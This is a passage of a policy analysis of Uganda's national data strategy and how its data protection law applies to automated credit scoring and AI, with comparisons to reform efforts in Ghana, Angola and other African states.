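Nalwoga told the panel that Uganda had launched a working draft the month before. The launch was a validation, in which the ICT ministry presented the draft to outside organisations for approval on 19 November 2024. Writing for CIPESA, Wanyama described the draft as a response to a 2022 review, which had found that government bodies shared little data, lacked common standards and did not trust the system. Consultations had involved 187 organisations, according to UN Global Pulse's *Shaping Uganda's future through data*.

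The strategy was still a draft in December 2025, as Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance's *Laying the Foundations for a Data-Driven Digital Economy* (2025) shows. The government finally launched it on 20 October 2026, 23 months after the validation. It is expected to cost 1.66 trillion shillings over five years, roughly $440 million. Masaba (2026), in *Uganda launches National Data Strategy*, gives the breakdown:

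| Source of money | Billion shillings | Use of money | Billion shillings |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Government | about 1,200 | Data infrastructure | 684.9 |
| Sale of data services | 333.6 | Data governance | 553 |
| Development partners | 55 | Research, innovation and entrepreneurship | 319 |
| Private sector | 54 | Use of data | 71.4 |
| | | People and culture | 34 |

The government is still looking for the money to fund these plans. Private companies would supply only about 3 percent of it, though Nalwoga had a large role for them in mind. The governance allocation averages about 110 billion shillings a year, some 200 times the PDPO's draft budget for 2026/27, so even a small share would greatly increase the office's funding. The breakdown does not show whether the office will receive any of it. If the data services that are meant to bring in income use personal data, the government will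 also have to reconcile them with the Act's ban on selling it.

Uganda's national data strategy includes a national data policy and law, stronger safeguards for personal information, and two data centres built to Tier IV, the highest standard of reliability. allAfrica's *Why ICT Ministry Launched Uganda's National Data Strategy 2026-2031* (2026) gives their target as 10 petabytes of "sovereign storage capacity". (Masaba gives the figure as 10 terabytes, which must be a mistake, since a single hard drive can hold that much.) Uganda is following Nalwoga's advice to adopt a strategy, but is using it to build national data centres, the kind of duplication she warned about. The centres need not hinder trade if Uganda keeps its current data transfer rules, but the planned data law could change those rules.

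The day after the launch, the head of the Uganda Bureau of Statistics, Chris Mukiza, declared the strategy illegal. He argued that the law makes his bureau responsible for coordinating national statistics and that the strategy duplicates its existing plans (allAfrica, *UBOS Declares ICT Ministry's National Data Strategy Illegal*, 2026). On 3 November the ICT minister, Justine Kasule Lumumba, gave the finance minister a month to convene a meeting on Mukiza's conduct. She said that statistics and data are different, and that the data protection law and the PDPO give her ministry a mandate over data (Kashaka, *Minister gives colleague ultimatum on UBOS chief's conduct*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, the bureau had launched three strategic documents of its own (allAfrica, *Ubos Unveils New Data Strategy to Support Uganda's Tenfold Economic Growth Ambition*, 2026).

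Neither side's legal argument is fully convincing, because it is not clear that control over statistics extends to data centres or that a law on personal data covers crop yields. But their work does overlap, since one of the strategy's targets is to raise the share of national development indicators backed by data from 36 to 80 percent, which is a job for statisticians. Sabiti had recommended in 2022 that governments involve their statistical offices in this work.

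### Ghana's strategy and CIPESA's work

Ghana, Nalwoga's other example, moved faster at first. Its Data Protection Commission began work on a national data strategy with a workshop in February 2024, with money from GIZ and technical help from Smart Africa and the non-profit Data-Pop Alliance (Data-Pop Alliance's *Technical Workshop Marks the Launch of Ghana's National Data Strategy*). By late June it was holding a validation workshop to finalise the text, which officials hoped would also guide Benin (Ghana's Ministry of Communications and Digitalization's *A two day national data strategy validation workshop held in Accra* (2024)). GIZ later congratulated Ghana on developing the strategy, Communications Africa reported. It is unclear what the government has done with it since, so Ghana's example does not yet show the benefits of having a strategy.

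CIPESA has been helping governments to apply the African Union's framework. Most of the work that Nanfuka lists for 2025 was training for judges of the East African Court of Justice, members of the region's legislative assembly, and more than 50 regulators and policymakers from southern Africa. The clearest result was in Lesotho, where officials revised a draft data management policy after a workshop in July and validated it in October. Liberia was drafting a policy that it expected to complete in early 2026. In Uganda, CIPESA helped to train 81 people at a workshop in November, and its agenda for the workshop included data categorisation.

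Much of this activity depends on European money. One major programme, the Data Governance in Africa Initiative, had €60 million from the European Union and five of its member states and was due to end in July 2026, according to EEAS's *The Gambia Moves Closer to Stronger Data Governance*. This makes Nalwoga's advice to look for financing more urgent than it was in 2024, especially for countries that have not themselves paid for a strategy or a working data protection office.

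## How data protection law reaches AI systems

Nalwoga has organised discussions about AI, but little of what she thinks about it is on record. She convened the Uganda Internet Governance Forum in Kampala on 2 August 2024. AI for social development was one of its five themes, and a panel on human rights and AI complained that AI systems often collect personal data without people's consent. The forum's *Uganda Internet Governance Report* (2024) includes a summary of Nalwoga's opening remarks, which covers membership, training and the new parliamentary forum but not AI. She sat on the ten-person committee that chose the topics, so she probably thought AI worth discussing, but she may not share the panel's opinions.

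In May 2025 she moderated a session for members of parliament at the African Internet Governance Forum in Dar es Salaam. It dealt with elections and disinformation. A separate session, run with the think tank Research ICT Africa, covered AI and suggested that members consider drafting an AI bill, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Parliamentarians Empowering Africa's Digital Future* (2025). (This summary calls Nalwoga a director at CIPESA, which may reflect a promotion or a mistake.)

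Nalwoga's work suggests that she sees data governance as the foundation of AI governance, though she is not known to have said so. She advises governments to sort their data, decide what each kind is for, and set up offices that can enforce the rules. AI systems need data, so a government that took this advice would have some control over what developers train on and what lenders, hospitals and ministries feed into a model. It is unclear from this whether she thinks Uganda also needs an AI law.

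CIPESA has been more explicit about AI. In its brief *Uganda's Digital Economy*, Namuyanja (2026) asks the government to update the law to deal with AI and biometric data, but identifies implementation and enforcement as the main challenge, which is close to Nalwoga's complaint about institutions.

### A loan decided by a model abroad

Lending is a useful test because Ugandan companies already automate it. Publicist East Africa's *The Invisible Banker* describes a market trader in Kampala who received an unsolicited loan offer of 300,000 shillings (about $80) on his phone. A system had scored his spending, airtime purchases and repayment history, and no loan officer was involved. MTN's MoSente loans work similarly, with credit limits that adjust automatically.

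Suppose a lender in Kampala makes loan offers by sending customers' records to a scoring model in Germany. The lender is the data controller, and the German company that runs the model on its behalf is a data processor. Uganda's *Data Protection and Privacy Act* (2019) does not mention AI, but it applies to nearly every stage of this arrangement.

The lender must first register with the PDPO and state why it processes personal data. The Act does not require the register to show whether a person or a model makes the decisions. Many digital lenders don't register. *A Comparative Perspective On Privacy Safeguards in Kenya and Uganda*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, cites a study that found all banks and insurers in both countries were registered, while digital lenders were among the least registered. The offences in the Quickloan case ran from 2023 to 2025,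 according to Business Times Uganda's *Uganda Secures First Criminal Conviction Under Data Protection Law*.

If the scoring is likely to create a high risk for borrowers, the lender must also carry out an impact assessment before the scoring starts. The assessment must describe the processing, its risks and the measures that address them, so it is the closest thing in Ugandan data law to a safety assessment of an AI system. The PDPO enforces this duty by asking organisations in their annual compliance reports whether they have done an assessment. This is a weak check, because by then a model may have been scoring people for months.

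The lender then needs a lawful basis. Section 7 allows processing without consent for steps that a customer requests before entering a contract. Someone who applies for a loan has made such a request, but Tendo had not, so a lender that scores people to find new customers probably needs their consent. Either way, the lender almost certainly needs consent to use mobile money records, because section 9, which covers financial information, has no exception for contracts. The Act requires consent to be freely given, but its weakness is that it doesn't specify whether consent still counts when a customer must agree to get the service.

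Any further use of data must also be compatible with the original purpose. The Quickloan borrower had shared his details to get a loan, which did not entitle the company to put them in a humiliating video, as PC Tech Magazine's *Director of Nano Loans Arraigned Over Misuse of Personal Data* explains. Training a model is a harder case. The lender could argue that using old repayment records to improve its scoring serves the purpose for which it collected them. The German company would find this harder to argue if it used the same records to improve a product it sells to others.

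Section 17 has an exception for statistical and research uses, but it applies only if the processing is "solely for the purpose for which the data was collected", a condition that nearly cancels the exception. A borrower can ask the lender to delete records it no longer has authority to keep, but deleting a record does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

The Act's accuracy rule works well for simple errors. A borrower can demand a correction if the lender has recorded a repaid loan as unpaid. The borrower's credit score may also count as personal data, since the definition includes expressions of opinion about a person. But a model can produce unfair results even when every record is correct. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* cites a 2025 audit of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, which found bias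 against small businesses led by women. At one Nigerian lender, women's approval rate was 23 percent lower than men's, although their repayment record was 17 percent better.

Those figures come from a single lender, but they show a gap in the accuracy rule. A woman the lender rejected might find nothing wrong in her file. She could argue that the score was misleading, which the Act also forbids. But she would need to know how the model had treated other people, and her right of access covers only her own data.

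Finally, because the model is in Germany, the lender must meet the Act's conditions for sending data abroad. It could avoid this step by running a model in Kampala, though that would not make a biased scoring model any less biased. The Kampala law firm Kirunda & Co notes in Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) that Sunflower, a Ugandan language model launched in October 2025, reduces the legal risk of sending data abroad.

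### Contesting the decision

Section 27 lets people require a controller, in writing, not to base decisions that significantly affect them solely on automatic processing of their data. If the controller makes such a decision anyway, it must notify the person as soon as reasonably practicable, and the person has 21 days to demand that it reconsider. The controller then has 21 days to explain what it has done. A person who is still dissatisfied has 14 days to complain to the regulator, which can order the controller to comply within seven days.

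None of this seems to help the borrower. Section 27(4) excludes decisions made while considering whether to enter a contract with the person, with a view to entering it, or while performing it. A loan is a contract, so the exclusion appears to cover a refusal and a later cut in the credit limit. It also removes the duty to notify, so the borrower may never learn that the decision was automated.

Section 27(4) also excludes decisions for any purpose that a law authorises or requires, which probably covers much of what ministries do. The right still applies in some cases, such as when a charity uses a program to choose who receives aid, but it is much narrower than the section's opening words suggest.

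By May 2026 Uganda had no leading court decision on AI, so this reading is untested. Chambers and Partners compares section 27 to the European Union's rule on automated decisions, which the EU's highest court applied to credit scoring in the SCHUFA case in 2023. The comparison helps decide whether a score counts as a decision, but the contract exclusion would still apply to a Ugandan borrower.

Article 14(5) of the African Union's Malabo Convention is stronger. It provides that nobody shall be subject to a decision that has legal effects on them, or affects them substantially, if the decision is "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate" personal aspects of them. A credit score would fit this description well. The person does not have to write to the lender first, and there is no exception for contracts.

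The article doesn't require the lender to notify the borrower or explain the decision, and because it appears among the rules on sensitive data, a lender might argue that it covers only that data. Like section 27, it also depends on the word "solely". A lender could tell an employee to approve each score without examining it, and neither text specifies how much human involvement is enough for a decision to no longer be "solely" automated.

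A Ugandan borrower could benefit from the article only if Uganda joined the convention. Ratification could help borrowers even more through Articles 11 and 12, which require an independent regulator with the power to fine.

The borrower can still make an ordinary complaint, for example that the lender used financial data without consent. The sensible first step is to ask the lender what data it holds. The PDPO can then order the lender to fix the problem, but the office is weak, so a quick result is unlikely. Appeals go to the ICT minister, whereas in Kenya they go to the High Court.

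Lawyers disagree about whether the PDPO can issue administrative fines. DLA Piper wrote that it can, while Wanyama wrote that it cannot. Wanyama's reading fits the Act better, because the Act expressly lets the regulator order a remedy but does not expressly let it impose fines.

The Quickloan case is a little more encouraging. LEX Africa (2025) reports that the court convicted the director only of operating without registration. The charge of processing data without consent ended in a court-approved reconciliation, and the borrower received compensation without having to bring a separate lawsuit. But because of the settlement, the court did not decide what counts as valid consent to a lending app.

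### Data law as AI law in other African states

Several governments are rewriting their data protection laws, and a few have AI in mind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*, published in March 2026, examines Nigeria, Kenya, Angola, Ghana, Mauritius, Botswana and Seychelles. TechCabal, reporting on the study, described data protection law as a "backdoor" for regulating AI. (It lists South Africa among the seven countries in place of Ghana.)

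That description clearly fits only Angola and Ghana. One Nigerian bill would make social media companies open offices in the country, and another would make app developers register and carry out annual impact assessments. Kenya's proposals followed an inquiry into WorldCoin, which had collected sensitive data from Kenyans. Mauritius wants to attract outsourcing business. Botswana and Seychelles were replacing laws that had proved unclear or had never come into use. These reforms may affect AI companies, but AI was not the main reason for them.

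Angola's data protection agency released its draft for consultation in March 2025. Unlike Uganda's Act, the draft deals with credit scoring directly. A lender would have to get consent to process credit data, explain its algorithm and criteria, and tell a rejected applicant if a credit report was the reason. Applicants could also refuse a fully automated evaluation that might profile them negatively. The draft's general right over automated decisions has an exception for contracts, as Uganda's does, but the controller would still have to explain how it reached the decision. Other articles would let people challenge an AI system's decisions and demand human participation in them.

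Article 82 of the draft would make it a crime to scrape, copy or transfer personal data without legal authorisation or consent. Scraping means using software to collect large amounts of material from websites, and developers obtain much of the text and images they use to train AI models this way. Offenders could face prison or a fine, and the penalty would double if they bypassed security measures, sought financial gain or took sensitive data. A company scraping personal data to train a commercial model would risk the doubled penalty. The ban applies whatever the purpose, so it could also apply to an academic who collects public posts to study disinformation.

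Uganda has no rule aimed at scraping. Its data protection Act lets organisations collect personal data from sources other than the person if that person has deliberately made it public, and it treats further use of publicly available data as compatible with the original purpose. But section 7 requires consent or another lawful basis, and does not list public availability as one. A company that trains a model on Ugandans' public posts may therefore be breaking the law even if it meets the rules on collection and purpose.

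Ghana's 2025 bill is broader, covering any new technology that processes personal data. It would require automated decisions to be explainable, open to challenge and subject to human oversight, whereas the country's 2012 law required organisations only to notify people of such decisions. The bill would also make personal data the property of the person it describes. This could strengthen people's position against AI developers, but it might also encourage them to sell their data cheaply.

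Regulators have used existing laws too. Senegal's data protection commission refused an employer's application to use facial recognition in a workplace and told the employer to record attendance in a less intrusive way. The commission was able to stop the system before it scanned anyone, without an AI law, because the employer had to ask permission first. Uganda's Act requires registration but does not generally require approval for a particular system.

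### Uganda's AI policy

Uganda had no AI law as of May 2026, according to Chambers and Partners. The ICT ministry was still choosing between a single AI Act and separate rules for each sector, though it had expected to decide by the end of 2025. The government's science and technology secretariat had recommended a law specifically on AI, and the communications regulator had set up a task force to write a national AI strategy.

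Uganda's government has been clearer about its enthusiasm for AI than about its plans to regulate it. In the foreword to an assessment by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2025), the minister described AI as a way to "leapfrog development". By March 2026 the ministry was also developing an emerging technologies strategy with a focus on AI. Unwanted Witness' *On the Development of Uganda's National Emerging Technologies Strategy* (2026) warned the ministry that data-driven systems were already influencing decisions in finance, digital identity, elections and public services.

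Data protection law has filled part of the gap, though perhaps less of it than some lawyers think. Chambers and Partners writes that the PDPO has asserted jurisdiction over foreign providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Google is one of these providers, but the PDPO's ruling against it dealt with registration and data transfers, not with how the company trains its models or what they can do.

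### Whether data law is a good basis for AI law

Chinasa Okolo, a computer scientist who studies AI governance in Africa, argues that data protection laws can serve as a base for AI law. The lending example partly supports her, because the Act already makes someone responsible for the borrower's data, limits its use and gives the borrower somewhere to complain. Uganda could protect borrowers much better by deleting the contract exclusion in section 27(4), or by adding a duty to explain the decision, as Angola proposes. Either change would take far less work than a new AI Act with its own regulator.

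Bitange Ndemo, formerly the top civil servant in Kenya's information ministry, argues that restrictive rules should wait until citizens see the value of data. He has a reasonable point about cost. Publicist East Africa reports that fewer than one in five Ugandans get credit from regulated institutions, and a lender that had to pay someone to review every 300,000-shilling loan might stop offering them. But people can't judge the value of their data if they don't know that a lender is using it. A duty to tell borrowers about automated scoring would help them see that value and wouldn't prevent lending. Ndemo's argument is stronger against broad bans, such as Angola's on scraping, than against rights to an explanation or human review.

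Both arguments leave a problem with the state, which Uganda's Act constrains least. If a ministry used a model to flag people for removal from a benefits list, it could claim the processing was necessary for a public duty. The people affected would then lose their right to object, and if a law authorised the decision, they would also lose their rights under section 27. Government bodies also have a poor record on data protection. In an Unwanted Witness study of 109 organisations in five countries, which CIPIT summarises, they scored 20 percent and health bodies scored 19 percent, the two lowest results.

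Courts may be more useful here than the PDPO. In 2021 Kenya's High Court quashed the rollout of a national identity card because the government had not first done an impact assessment. Uganda's Regulations contain a similar duty, though no court there has yet enforced it. Ugandans could also rely on the constitutional right to privacy, as Dutch campaigners used human rights law in 2020 to challenge a secret system that scored people's risk of fraud.

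Some harms from AI don't involve misuse of personal data. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misled a customer. The airline could have handled that customer's data perfectly and still given the wrong answer. In Uganda, someone in the same position would have to rely on consumer or contract law. Lenders also answer to regulators other than the data protection authority. CIPESA's *Uganda Digital Economy Brief* cites digital lending guidelines that the Uganda Microfinance Regulatory Authority issued in January 2024.

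Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, fall partly within the Act. Its definition of information includes images and sounds, so using a politician's photograph to make a fake video may count as processing personal data without consent. A prosecutor might also try section 36, which prohibits unlawfully altering personal data. A fake video of anonymous people stuffing ballot boxes could do more damage to an election, but the Act probably wouldn't cover it because it identifies nobody. The Computer Misuse Act would fit deepfakes better, but Uganda's Constitutional Court struck down several of its provisions in March 2026, and Parliament had not replaced them by May. At the session Nalwoga moderated in Dar es Salaam, members of parliament were advised to update their electoral laws.

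Data protection law is least useful for regulating powerful general models built abroad. Ugandan law has no separate category for them. The PDPO could order a local bank to stop sending customer records to such a model, but it would have trouble inspecting the training data or making a foreign developer retrain the model. Even if it could, some of the most serious risks would remain, because a model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers is dangerous whether or not its developer trained it on Ugandans' personal data.
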